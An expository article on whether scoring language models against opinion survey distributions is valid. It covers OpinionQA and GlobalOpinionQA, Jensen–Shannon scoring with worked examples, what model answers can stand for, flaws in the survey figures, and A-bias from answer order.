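# Validity Problems in Scoring Language Model Answers Against Opinion Survey Distributions

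## How a model is scored against an opinion survey

To score a language model against an opinion survey, researchers ask it the survey's multiple-choice questions, convert its answers into percentages, and measure how closely those percentages match the answers of a country or social group. They use the result as evidence that the model's output resembles one group's opinions more than another's, such as Americans' more than Russians' or high earners' more than low earners'.

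The method took its present form in 2023. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with the American public on the OpinionQA question set. A few months later, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) did the same across countries with the GlobalOpinionQA set. Later studies have mostly kept the overall procedure but changed its components. Every component affects the final score, which is a single number between 0 and 1.

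### What a survey yields

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveys people in dozens of countries each year. For a report on views of Russia, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 45,658 people across 37 countries. What it publishes for each question is a table of shares. One question in Pew Research Center's *Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026) concerned the state of the respondent's national economy, and the answers from two countries came out like this, in per cent:

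| | Very good | Somewhat good | Somewhat bad | Very bad | Don't know or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 25 | 43 | 27 | 1 |
| Sweden | 4 | 65 | 27 | 4 | 0 |

Each row is a reference distribution, which gives the share of a human population that chose each option. Each share is the number of people who chose the option divided by the number who answered. Pollsters usually also weight respondents so that under-represented groups count for more, and Santurkar and colleagues used Pew's weights in this way.

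The other main source is the World Values Survey, which an international network of social scientists has run in waves since 1981. According to Durmus and colleagues, each participating country must interview a nationally representative sample of at least 1,200 adults, using a translation of one master questionnaire.

A reference distribution has its own measurement error. Pew polled Hungary twice in 2024 on the economy question, by telephone in February and face to face in the spring. The share answering "very bad" was 29 per cent by telephone and 15 per cent face to face. Some of that gap may be a real change of mood between the two dates, but Pew advises caution when comparing results across survey modes. A model would get a different score depending on which of the two polls was used as the reference.

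### What a language model yields

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, or a single letter. Given any text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the text is a survey question with lettered options, a researcher can look up the probabilities for "A", "B" and so on, which are called token probabilities.

In ordinary use, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Asking the model the same question a hundred times and counting the replies therefore gives a second set of percentages, the sampled answers. A third set, the stated percentages, comes from asking the model to write what share of people would choose each option. The three sets can differ, but any of them can serve as the model answer distribution, the counterpart of a row in Pew's table.

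The kind of model also matters. A base model has been trained only to predict text, on a large collection drawn mostly from the internet. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions or suit human preferences, and the result is called an instruction-tuned model. A common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's outputs and the model is trained to favour the ones they prefer. This later training can change which option gets the most probability and how much it gets. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF, typically put more than 99 per cent of the probability on one option, a level of agreement that no large human population shows on a contested question.

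### The procedure in order

1. Choose the questions and the population. Many survey items do not survive the move to a model. Santurkar and colleagues dropped questions whose wording depended on an earlier answer and rewrote those that referred back to one. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, cut the latest wave of the World Values Survey to 144 questions, leaving out, among others, those that need actual experience to answer. The population can be a whole country or a group within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

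2. Write the prompt. It contains the question, the lettered options and some cue for an answer. Durmus and colleagues ended theirs with "my answer would be" and an opening bracket, so that a letter was the natural next token. An instruction placed before the question, such as to answer as someone from Turkey would, turns the exercise into a different one: a test of how the model portrays Turks.

3. Obtain an answer distribution. With token probabilities, this means taking the probability of each option letter, discarding all other tokens and rescaling what is left to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "A" 0.30, "B" 0.10 and everything else 0.60. The model answer distribution is then 75 per cent A and 25 per cent B. The discarded part can be large. Santurkar and colleagues, who checked this, report that the option letters held at least 30 per cent of the probability on average, and considerably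 more in the instruction-tuned models.

4. Deal with refusals. Surveys record people who decline to answer, and a model may decline as well. Santurkar and colleagues took the refusal option out of both distributions and compared refusal rates separately. Durmus and colleagues print prompts in which "DK/Refused" (DK for "don't know") appears as one more lettered option.

5. Compute a distance between the two distributions for each question, and turn it into a similarity by subtracting it from 1.

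6. Average the similarities over all the questions, normally with equal weight. There is a catch here. As *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) points out, most questions in GlobalOpinionQA went to only a few countries, so the averages for two countries can rest on different questions. That study compared seven countries and kept only the questions that all seven had answered.

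7. Rank the populations by their averages. Neighbouring places in such a ranking can be almost tied. In the results of Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scores 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile. Egypt, at the bottom, has 0.786.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

OpinionQA consists of 1,498 questions from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel, a standing pool of about 10,000 people in the United States. Topics include guns, driverless cars, race and personal finance. Because Pew records respondents' demographics, Santurkar and colleagues could compute reference distributions for 60 demographic groups as well as for the whole public. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four base and five instruction-tuned, and read the answers from token probabilities. Their score used the Wasserstein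 distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along an ordered scale to turn one distribution into the other.

Each of the 60 groups resembled the general public more than any of the nine models did. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

The base models' answers came closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models leaned towards those of liberal, well-educated and well-off respondents, and Santurkar and colleagues note that this fits what OpenAI had published about the people it hired to give feedback. All the models matched some groups poorly, including widowed people and those aged 65 or over. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group modestly raised most models' scores for that group, but the gaps between groups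 remained.

The scores by income show what "leaned towards" amounts to:

| | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) | 0.692 | 0.708 |

The instruction-tuned model is further from both groups than the base model is, and the order of the two groups flips because it moved away from the poor somewhat more than from the rich. The drop in score is several times larger than the gap between rich and poor in either row. Much of the drop probably comes from the instruction-tuned model putting nearly all the probability on one option. When Santurkar and colleagues sharpened the human distributions in the same way, so that each group's most common answer had nearly all the probability, text-davinci-003 matched liberals and moderates well.

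GlobalOpinionQA extended the comparison to other countries. Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. The same team's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023) describes the published file, which gives the options for each question and a list of percentages per country. Durmus and colleagues scored one Anthropic model, tuned with RLHF and with Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model against a written set of principles. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance.

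When asked the questions as written, the model gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. Durmus and colleagues think this is probably because the training text and human feedback were mostly in English, but they did not show this. When the questions were translated into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers were still not closest to those of people who speak those languages.

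Asking the model how someone from a given country would answer made its answers more similar to that country's survey responses, though individual answers could be crude. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 per cent by default and 73.9 per cent when asked to answer as a Russian. About 31 per cent of Russian respondents chose that option.

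A study of only one model cannot show which stage of training produced the resemblance to the West. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* tested nine open models on GlobalOpinionQA before and after the later stages of training. Before those stages, all nine models' answers were closer to Nigeria's than to those of the United States, and afterwards the order was reversed. This is slightly at odds with a remark by Durmus and colleagues, who varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled. The two results may be compatible, since comparing different amounts of RLHF is not the same as comparing models before and after the later stages.

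The broad pattern has held up in newer models. Liu and colleagues tested a set of models that includes GPT-5, using stated percentages and a Wasserstein-based score instead of token probabilities and the Jensen–Shannon distance. They still found close agreement with the United States and Canada and weak agreement with Egypt and Myanmar. DeepSeek-R1 was not especially close to China. Agreement between such different methods makes it less likely that the Western tilt comes from one way of reading the answers, but it gives little indication of how far to trust any single score.

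### From KL divergence to a similarity score

The Jensen–Shannon distance builds on a simpler quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A pollster who expects the wrong shares of answers will find some answers more surprising than someone who knew the true shares would, and some less. The KL divergence is the average extra surprise per answer. It is zero when the expected shares are exactly right, and it grows quickly when an answer the pollster thought rare turns out to be common.

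Write P for the true shares and M for the expected ones. Then, adding up over all the options o:

KL(P, M) = sum of P(o) × log₂( P(o) / M(o) )

As a score for comparing a model with a country, this has two drawbacks. It becomes infinite if M gives zero to an option that somebody chose, and it changes when P and M trade places. The Jensen–Shannon construction gets round both by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them. With P now the model answer distribution and Q the reference distribution:

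- M = (P + Q) / 2
- Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)
- Jensen–Shannon distance = the square root of the divergence
- similarity = 1 − distance

The midpoint gives some weight to every option that has weight in P or Q, so the distance is always finite. Swapping P and Q doesn't change it. With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no option. Durmus and colleagues name the measure but don't give a formula or a base. The calculation below uses base 2.

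### One question worked through

One question in GlobalOpinionQA asks which matters more, a good democracy or a strong economy. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested assigned "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent. Among survey respondents, 41.2 per cent chose it in the United States, 48.67 per cent in Turkey and 83.08 per cent in Russia.

These figures cover only one of the answers. They can be scored by treating the question as having two options and assigning the remainder to "a good democracy". This is a simplification because the remainder may include people who did not know. Pew Research Center's *Russia's Weakened Democratic Embrace* gives the Russian preference for a strong economy as almost six to one, whereas the split used here, 83.08 to 16.92, is about five to one. Either the two ratios come from different polls or part of the remainder did not choose democracy.

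For the United States the inputs are:

| | Strong economy | Good democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model (P) | 0.0135 | 0.9865 |
| United States (Q) | 0.4120 | 0.5880 |
| Midpoint (M) | 0.21275 | 0.78725 |

The model's divergence from the midpoint is

KL(P, M) = 0.0135 × log₂(0.0135 / 0.21275) + 0.9865 × log₂(0.9865 / 0.78725) = −0.054 + 0.321 = 0.267

and that of the American public is

KL(Q, M) = 0.412 × log₂(0.412 / 0.21275) + 0.588 × log₂(0.588 / 0.78725) = 0.393 − 0.248 = 0.145

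Half of each, added together, gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.206. Its square root is 0.454, and 1 − 0.454 is a similarity of about 0.55. The same steps for the other two countries complete the picture:

| | Chose "strong economy" | Divergence | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.206 | 0.454 | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 0.260 | 0.510 | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 0.603 | 0.776 | 0.22 |

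The ranking looks sensible, since the more a country prefers a strong economy, the lower it scores. The scores themselves are harder to interpret. On the two-option reading, a narrow majority of Turks preferred democracy, as the model did, but Turkey still scores below one half because the model chose democracy with near-certainty. An imaginary country where everyone chose democracy would have scored 0.92, well above all three real ones. A low similarity score can therefore mean that the model favours the other side or that it favours the same side far more heavily than people do, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone.

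In the full procedure this question would be one of many in each country's average. Even so, its American score of 0.55 depends on several decisions that another team could have made differently:

- which option came first, which letter it carried and how the prompt put the question;
- the cue that asked for one of the listed options and left no room to decline or qualify;
- the use of token probabilities instead of sampled answers or stated percentages;
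- the treatment of people who did not know, whom the two-option version counts as choosing democracy;
- the poll that supplied the reference distribution, since national opinion on such a question shifts over the years;
- the measure itself: natural logarithms would turn the 0.55 into 0.62, and leaving out the square root would turn it into 0.79, before any change to another distance;
- the choice of an instruction-tuned model, when a base model would probably have spread its probability more evenly and so, on a question that splits Americans this closely, have scored higher whatever its leanings, as would a uniform baseline, an imaginary respondent that gives every option the same probability.

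## Deciding what the model's answers are meant to stand for

Researchers must decide what the model's percentages stand for before making any of these decisions, but studies often leave that choice unstated. When a model assigns 98.65 per cent to the answer "a good democracy", the figure could be a description of what its users will read, an estimate of what a public thinks, or the result of polling simulated people. Each interpretation calls for a different prompt and changes the meaning of a given gap between the model's answers and a country's.

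| Reading | Prompt that fits | A close match would mean | A mismatch would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed position | The question as a user might put it, naming no country or persona | Users receive the answers in roughly the proportions in which the country's people give them | Users receive a different mix, though the model has made no factual error |
| Prediction | A request for the share of a named population that would choose each option | The model holds accurate information about that population | The prediction is wrong |
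| Simulated sample | A description of one person per session, with the descriptions matching the population's make-up | The answers might replace a real poll, provided they also fit the individuals described | The sample cannot replace respondents |

### Expressed position

Researchers who want to know what a model tells people ask it the survey question unchanged. Durmus and colleagues say their default prompt serves this purpose. Survey questions have no correct answers, as Santurkar and colleagues point out, so any reply, even a refusal, conveys an opinion to the user and may influence what that user later believes. If the model's answers didn't match Turkey's survey results, a developer would learn that Turkish users are reading a different mix of answers from the one Turks themselves would give.

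This reading depends on the survey format resembling real use. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether a liberal lean measured with multiple-choice questions also appears in conversation.

### Prediction

A prediction can be judged right or wrong only if the prompt makes clear what the model should predict. "How would someone from Russia answer?" is ambiguous because it could ask for one person's likeliest answer or for the share of Russians who would give each answer. A perfect forecaster who took it the first way would always name the most common answer, and would look far too confident when compared with the survey shares. Ambiguity does not explain every failure, however. When asked to answer a question about sex between unmarried adults as a Russian would, the model tested by Durmus and colleagues assigned "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5 per cent. In the survey, 42.1 per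 cent of Russians chose that answer, making it the most common one, so the model was wrong under either reading.

Asking the model directly for the share of people who would choose each answer usually works better. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared the two kinds of request on 1,680 answer distributions from an American survey, each for one question and one demographic group. The direct request came closer to the human distribution in 77.3 per cent of them. The exceptions included questions on which nearly everyone agreed. On those questions, the model overstated the disagreement when asked for shares, and a single repeated answer was closer to the human distribution.

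Repeating the request helps show whether a mismatch comes from a wrong prediction or from chance. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) tested models on a survey of security experts. Each model produced much the same distribution from run to run, but these distributions differed from the experts', so more runs would not have closed the gap.

### Simulated sample

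A simulated sample has to meet a stricter test, because poll respondents' answers depend on who they are. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey. For each person, two small open models read a description built from 20 facts, such as age, education and party, and then answered 42 questions.

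When the prompt included the country's name, the models ranked countries with moderate accuracy, but they showed almost no ability to predict individuals' answers. Within a country, the median correlation between a person's real and simulated answers never exceeded 0.028, whereas a simple regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210. The simulated answers also had only about 0.6 of the spread of the human answers. Changing the prompt from "be this person" to "predict this person's answer" made no detectable difference in the one model that allowed a fair comparison.

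Both models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and larger ones may do better. But *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found the same imbalance with models from Anthropic, which reproduced a group's overall spread of answers much more easily than its members' individual answers. The difference matters to anyone who needs one answer per respondent. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly compared groups, which leaves open what a predicted distribution implies about a single person.

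### The readings can disagree about the same model

The choice of reading matters more because a model's answers can differ between readings. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared token probabilities with stated percentages for three open models on the World Values Survey, instructing each model to respond as a typical member of a given country. They call the token probabilities the model's behaviour and the stated percentages its knowledge. The leading answer differed between the two on 37 per cent of questions.

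| | Token probabilities | Stated percentages | Human respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the country's answers | 0.765–0.804 | 0.843–0.875 | |
| Accuracy of the leading answer | 0.748–0.813 | 0.765–0.809 | |
| Spread (entropy; higher is more even) | 0.17–0.51 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.766 |

The accuracy row gives full credit when the model's top answer matches the country's, and partial credit when it is nearby on the scale. The percentages that models state are not clearly more accurate by this measure. They score higher on similarity because they are spread widely across the options, as people's answers are.

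A high score under the prediction reading therefore need not reflect anything the model would say to a user, or any knowledge of the country. When Liu and colleagues left the country out of the prompt, one model's stated percentages matched Mongolia second best of the 66 countries and regions, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Both the model's percentages and Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options.

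### Disagreement between people and randomness in a model

A deeper objection is that matching figures can measure different things, even when the prompt and the reading fit. Suppose 59 per cent of Americans prefer democracy and a model gives democracy a probability of 0.59. The American figure measures disagreement among many people, each of whom gave one answer and would probably give it again next week. The model's figure measures uncertainty or randomness in one system, whose reply varies from draw to draw.

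Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) argue in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that surveys are designed to collect statistics about many individuals, so it is unclear how to interpret the answers of one model. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that an even spread of answers may reflect either real human disagreement or uncertainty that has no basis in what people think.

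Some evidence suggests that variation in a model's answers can match human disagreement in amount but not in pattern. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026) compared how much human experts disagreed in identifying people's values with how much models' answers varied between prompts. One model, from DeepSeek, varied almost exactly as much as the experts disagreed, but not on the same values.

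### Scoring one American against America

The objection is easier to see if we replace the model with a real American and score that person's one answer to the question about democracy and the economy against the American distribution, using the Jensen–Shannon formula from the worked example.

The person's distribution P puts 1 on the chosen option and 0 on the other. If q is the share of Americans who gave the same answer, the midpoint M is (1 + q)/2 on that option and (1 − q)/2 on the other. For someone who chose "a good democracy", q is 0.588 and M is 0.794 and 0.206:

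- KL(P, M) = 1 × log₂(1 / 0.794) = 0.333
- KL(Q, M) = 0.588 × log₂(0.588 / 0.794) + 0.412 × log₂(0.412 / 0.206) = −0.255 + 0.412 = 0.157
- divergence = (0.333 + 0.157) / 2 = 0.245

The distance is the square root, 0.495, so the similarity is 0.505, or about 0.51. For someone who chose "a strong economy", q is 0.412 and M is 0.706 and 0.294:

- KL(P, M) = log₂(1 / 0.706) = 0.502
- KL(Q, M) = 0.412 × log₂(0.412 / 0.706) + 0.588 × log₂(0.588 / 0.294) = −0.320 + 0.588 = 0.268
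- divergence = (0.502 + 0.268) / 2 = 0.385

This gives a distance of 0.621 and a similarity of about 0.38. A randomly chosen American gives the democracy answer with probability 0.588 and the economy answer with probability 0.412, so their expected score is 0.588 × 0.505 + 0.412 × 0.379, or about 0.45, compared with the model's 0.55.

By this measure, then, the model resembles Americans more than the average American does, and slightly more than an American who shares its preference for democracy. The calculation also simplifies to a general formula that works for any number of options:

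divergence = 1 + ½ [ q log₂ q − (1 + q) log₂(1 + q) ]

A single respondent's score depends only on how many people gave the same answer. When opinion splits evenly between two options, no single respondent can score above 0.44. A group of ten Americans split six to four in favour of democracy would score 0.99.

The result holds for the Wasserstein distance as well as the Jensen–Shannon distance. With two options, the Wasserstein score is 1 minus the difference between the shares, which gives the average American 0.52 and the model 0.60. Both measures compare the distributions of answers in groups, so one person's answers score poorly. The human baselines in OpinionQA do not reveal this because they compare whole demographic groups with the public.

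A model that gives the same answer nearly every time is much like the single respondent. Reporting the share of people who agree with it would be more direct. On the two-option reading, 58.8 per cent of Americans, 51.3 per cent of Turks and 16.9 per cent of Russians chose the answer that the model favoured. These figures keep the three countries in the same order without implying that the model should have been undecided.

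### Counting the answers that users receive

One reply to the objection is that a deployed model answers millions of people, so its probabilities correspond to how often those people read each answer. If every user asks the democracy question in the same words and the software samples answers according to the token probabilities, about 14 in every 1,000 users will read that a strong economy matters more. Comparing that figure with the 412 in 1,000 Americans who think so means comparing two counts of people.

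The reply works for the expressed-position reading only if the measured probabilities are the ones that produce users' answers. A setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before each draw without changing the model. At a temperature near zero, every user would get the democracy answer, and the similarity to the United States would fall from 0.55 to 0.51. At a temperature of 2, the economy answer's share would rise from 1.35 to about 10.5 per cent, and the similarity would rise to 0.69. A study that relies on this reply should therefore use the settings of the product it describes. It should also vary the wording of the prompt, since users phrase their prompts differently and this causes some of the variety in the answers they read.

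A model can match the survey distribution without showing any one user both sides of an argument. If it gave each answer as often as Americans do, it would score 1, but each user would get one side by chance and might get the other on asking again.

### Treating the model as many voices

Another reply is that a language model is not one respondent. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) starts from the fact that training text comes from many authors with incompatible beliefs. To predict how a document continues, a model has to infer what sort of author is writing it.

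Andreas illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed one set of statements (type A), one third believed another set (type B), and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had a single author. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 articles without author labels and then had it generate new ones. Of these, 31 per cent were consistent with a type A author, 33 per cent with a type B author, and 36 per cent only with an author who believed both sets. A simple classifier could predict the author's type from the model's internal state halfway through an article with 98 per cent accuracy.

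On this view, the probability of an answer is an average over possible authors:

P(answer | question) = sum over authors of P(author | question) × P(answer | author, question)

The spread would then come from differences between people after all. Andreas accepts that a model trained on such text has no beliefs of its own as a whole, and that only the individual authors it imitates have beliefs. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) applies the idea to surveys by giving a model the whole questionnaire in one conversation, repeating this many times, and treating each conversation as one respondent.

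The encyclopedia supports part of the argument, since the generated articles reproduced the mix of authors fairly well. But that mix weighted authors by how many articles they wrote. Internet text is weighted in a similar way, so someone who writes a thousand posts counts far more than someone who writes one, and people who write nothing do not count at all. Even a perfect ensemble of the authors would therefore not be a sample of a country's adults.

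Training after the text-prediction stage weakens the argument further, because Andreas's reasoning concerns models that learn to predict text and fits base models best. When an instruction-tuned model puts more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option, as text-davinci-003 often did, it retains little of the ensemble on that question. All four models that Libovický tested were instruction-tuned.

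If each conversation stood for a respondent, its answers should also fit the patterns found in a person's answers. Libovický's tests found that the models' answers were not related to one another in the way people's are. Wang's simulations point in the same direction. In a repeated run with the same descriptions, 95 per cent of the variation the model produced within countries was random variation between runs, so little of it reflected differences between the people described.

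The idea that a conversation with a model represents one survey respondent is a hypothesis that may hold for some models and not others. It is most plausible for base models that complete whole questionnaires, and researchers can test it by checking whether each simulated respondent's answers are coherent.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. For an opinion question, survey researchers check whether people's answers stay the same when the wording changes trivially, and whether they are consistent with answers to related questions and with relevant behaviour. Passing these checks with people does not show that a question would pass them with a language model, which can choose the same multiple-choice option for quite different reasons.

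The original studies acknowledge much of this. Durmus and colleagues note that the surveys were not designed for language models, which limits the construct validity of the measures. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe and say that developers should not treat it as a benchmark to optimise indiscriminately. They also say that language models have no opinions of their own and instead reflect those of the people involved in making them.

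Saying that a model reflects a group's opinions suggests that it does so fairly consistently across topics. Santurkar and colleagues counted the share of topics on which the group closest to a model was also the group closest to it overall. Across the nine models, the share ranged from 0.39 to 0.62. Even text-davinci-003, whose answers leaned liberal overall, was closest to conservatives on religion. They acknowledge that people hold mixed views too, but a single label such as "liberal" hides a lot of variation between topics in a model like this.

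Construct validity also depends on what the answers are taken to stand for. Evidence that the model's multiple-choice answers match what it says in free conversation would support a claim about the positions it expresses, but not a claim that it can replace survey respondents, which needs evidence at the level of individuals.

### Whether a model should match a population

Even a valid measurement of similarity would leave open whether more similarity is better. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can accommodate people who disagree:

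- Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of acceptable positions, means presenting all the reasonable answers. On the democracy question, the model would give the case for each side.
- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a particular perspective on request.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. A model that matched the United States would favour the economy in 41.2 per cent of its replies.

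Survey scores test distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues argue that this kind of pluralism is essential wherever a model has to represent a population, for instance when researchers use the model to try out a questionnaire before a costly survey. They also prefer comparing distributions to comparing averages, because groups of people and probabilistic models both have distributions. They argue that human variation carries information, which training towards an average preference treats as noise.

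They also see limits. A model that reproduces opinions in proportion will often express a harmful view if that view is common. Randomness is a problem where developers need tight control over what a model does. A general assistant also has no obvious target population. On the democracy question, for example, the American and Russian distributions are 0.375 apart in Jensen–Shannon distance, so no single set of answers can have a similarity above about 0.81 to both. Knowing the user's nationality would let the model tailor its answers, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that steering towards groups can deepen polarisation and create echo chambers.

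For an ordinary assistant, Overton pluralism is probably the better aim, since it shows each user the range of opinion. It cannot be measured with a survey score, because an answer that sets out both sides doesn't match any single lettered option. Research on it by country is also scarce. In a review of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani found ten that tested distributional pluralism against countries or regions and none that did so for Overton pluralism, although the review's criteria were strict.

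### Limits of the human figures

The reference distribution is also an estimate, though the discussion so far has taken it as given. Which of its flaws matter most depends on what the model's answers are meant to stand for.

Durmus and colleagues' published formula contains no survey weights. Suppose that graduates make up 40 per cent of a sample but 25 per cent of the population, and that 30 per cent of graduates and 48 per cent of everyone else prefer a strong economy. The unweighted share is 40.8 per cent and the weighted share is 43.5 per cent. The model from the worked example would score 0.55 against the unweighted share and 0.53 against the weighted share. The effect can also be negligible. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports that reweighting to population shares changed one divergence only from 0.0108 to 0.0109.

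Surveys have sampling error, so a model that matched the population perfectly would still score slightly below 1. The World Values Survey samples that Libovický lists range from 1,200 respondents in Czechia to 3,036 in China. For an evenly split question, simple random sampling gives margins of error of about 2.8 and 1.8 percentage points, respectively. If the poll missed the true share by one standard error, a perfect model would score about 0.99 with 1,200 respondents and 0.94 with a subgroup of 50. Wu and Bodhwani recommend carrying this uncertainty through to the result.

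**Averages.** Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that a national figure hides variation within the country. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second prefer option A. A model that assigns 20 per cent to the first group and 80 per cent to the second is wrong about both, yet it matches the national figure of 50 per cent exactly.

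A poll about a sitting president is a poor reference for a model that people use after he has left office. OpinionQA, for example, included a question about approval of Joe Biden, and text-davinci-003 assigned over 99 per cent probability to approval. If the model's answer is meant to predict a survey result, the prompt can name the survey year, but an answer meant as an expressed position belongs to the present and needs a recent poll for comparison.

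**Interview mode.** According to Libovický, World Values Survey interviewers talk to people and record a number for each answer. Respondents may adjust their answers to make a good impression, which researchers call social desirability bias. Santurkar and colleagues also report past problems of this kind in the Pew panel. Under the prediction reading, a model that correctly inferred people's private opinions could lose points because respondents had not stated those opinions in the survey.

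Any change of language or wording leaves the model and the population answering different questions. People answered in their own languages, while Wang's models read everything in English. Libovický had native speakers check machine translations against the official World Values Survey versions, but had also reworded questions to prevent refusals. For example, "your life" became "human life", which a respondent may well judge differently.

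People in one country may choose "strongly agree" more readily than people with the same views elsewhere. For example, half the public in each of two countries might agree with a statement, but on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", responses might split 10, 40, 40 and 10 per cent in the first country and 25 per cent for each option in the second. A model that matches the first country exactly would have a similarity of only 0.73 to the second, even if the two publics differ only in how readily they say "strongly".

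Comparing two groups' survey answers requires what survey researchers call measurement equivalence, which means that the same answer has the same meaning in both groups. This condition can also fail between people and models. Respondents in the European Social Survey saw cards with labelled scales, but for most questions Wang gave the models only a range of numbers. On 11 of the 42 questions, the reference model put the countries in roughly the reverse of their survey order, and in 10 of those, higher numbers meant less of what the question asked about. The reversals largely disappeared when Wang labelled the two ends of the scale in words.

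## Answer order, labels and prompt wording

Other features of a prompt besides an unlabelled scale can change a model's answers. A model may favour whichever option comes first or last. It may also show label bias, which means favouring a label such as "A" whatever option it stands for. The instruction above the question, the wording of the question and the number of points on the scale can also affect the answers.

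To find out which of these is at work, a researcher has to change one and hold the others still:

| To test for | Change | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The place of each option in the list | The letter attached to each option |
| Label bias | The letter attached to each option | The order of the options |
| Wording | The instruction or the question text | The options, their letters and their order |
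| Scale format | The number of points, or the words attached to them | The question and the instruction |

An order effect is any change in a model's answers caused by moving the options. When answers are sampled, part of the difference between two prompts is chance. If a model is evenly split between two options and gives 50 answers to each prompt, the difference in the share choosing one option has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so a 15-point shift on a single question is weak evidence of an order effect. Running the original prompt twice shows how large this noise is. Using token probabilities instead of sampled answers largely avoids it.

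### A-bias

The usual test swaps the options but keeps the letters in alphabetical order, so "A" is always at the top. For example, a question might ask whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.7 in either order, a strong economy gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The order-averaged answer is the mean of the two, 0.5.

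Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measure this pull with a quantity they call A-bias. For a question with k options,

A-bias = (probability of "A", averaged over all orders of the options) − 1/k

Each option has the letter "A" in an equal share of the orders, so a model whose answers did not depend on order or letters would give "A" an average probability of 1/k and have an A-bias of zero. The imaginary model has an A-bias of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. On this question, A-bias can range from −0.5, for a model that never answers "A", to 0.5, for one that always does.

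An A-bias of 0.2 is enough to decide which country the model seems to resemble. With the Jensen–Shannon distance and the survey shares used earlier (41.2 per cent of Americans and 83.08 per cent of Russians chose the economy), the similarities are:

| | Model's share for "strong economy" | Similarity to the United States | Similarity to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy listed first | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
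| Democracy listed first | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Order-averaged answer | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The score also depends on what the researcher averages. Averaging the model's probabilities across answer orders and then scoring the result gives 0.92 for the United States, whereas scoring each order separately and averaging the scores gives 0.83. A researcher who asked once, in a random order, should expect the lower figure. Researchers who report an "average over orders" need to specify which they computed.

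Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured A-bias in 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They asked each question with its answer choices in every possible order, up to 5,000 orders, or 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. Every model showed substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give nearly the same letter every time. Instruction-tuned models had about as much A-bias as base models.

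For example, on the question about a person's sex, GPT-2 could seem to represent a population with far too many men when the options are in the standard order, and far too many women when they are reversed.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the experiments on the opinion questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, leaving out OpenAI's models, and report very similar results. One might have expected less A-bias on questions where the model leans clearly to one side. The census questions ask about facts that don't apply to a model, such as health insurance and military service, so it may have little to base its answers on except the layout of the prompt.

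A-bias measures a model's preference for only one letter. On a question with four options, a model that gave "A" a probability of 0.25 and "D" the remaining 0.75 in every order would have an A-bias of zero. Reporting the average probability of every letter is safer and takes no extra prompts.

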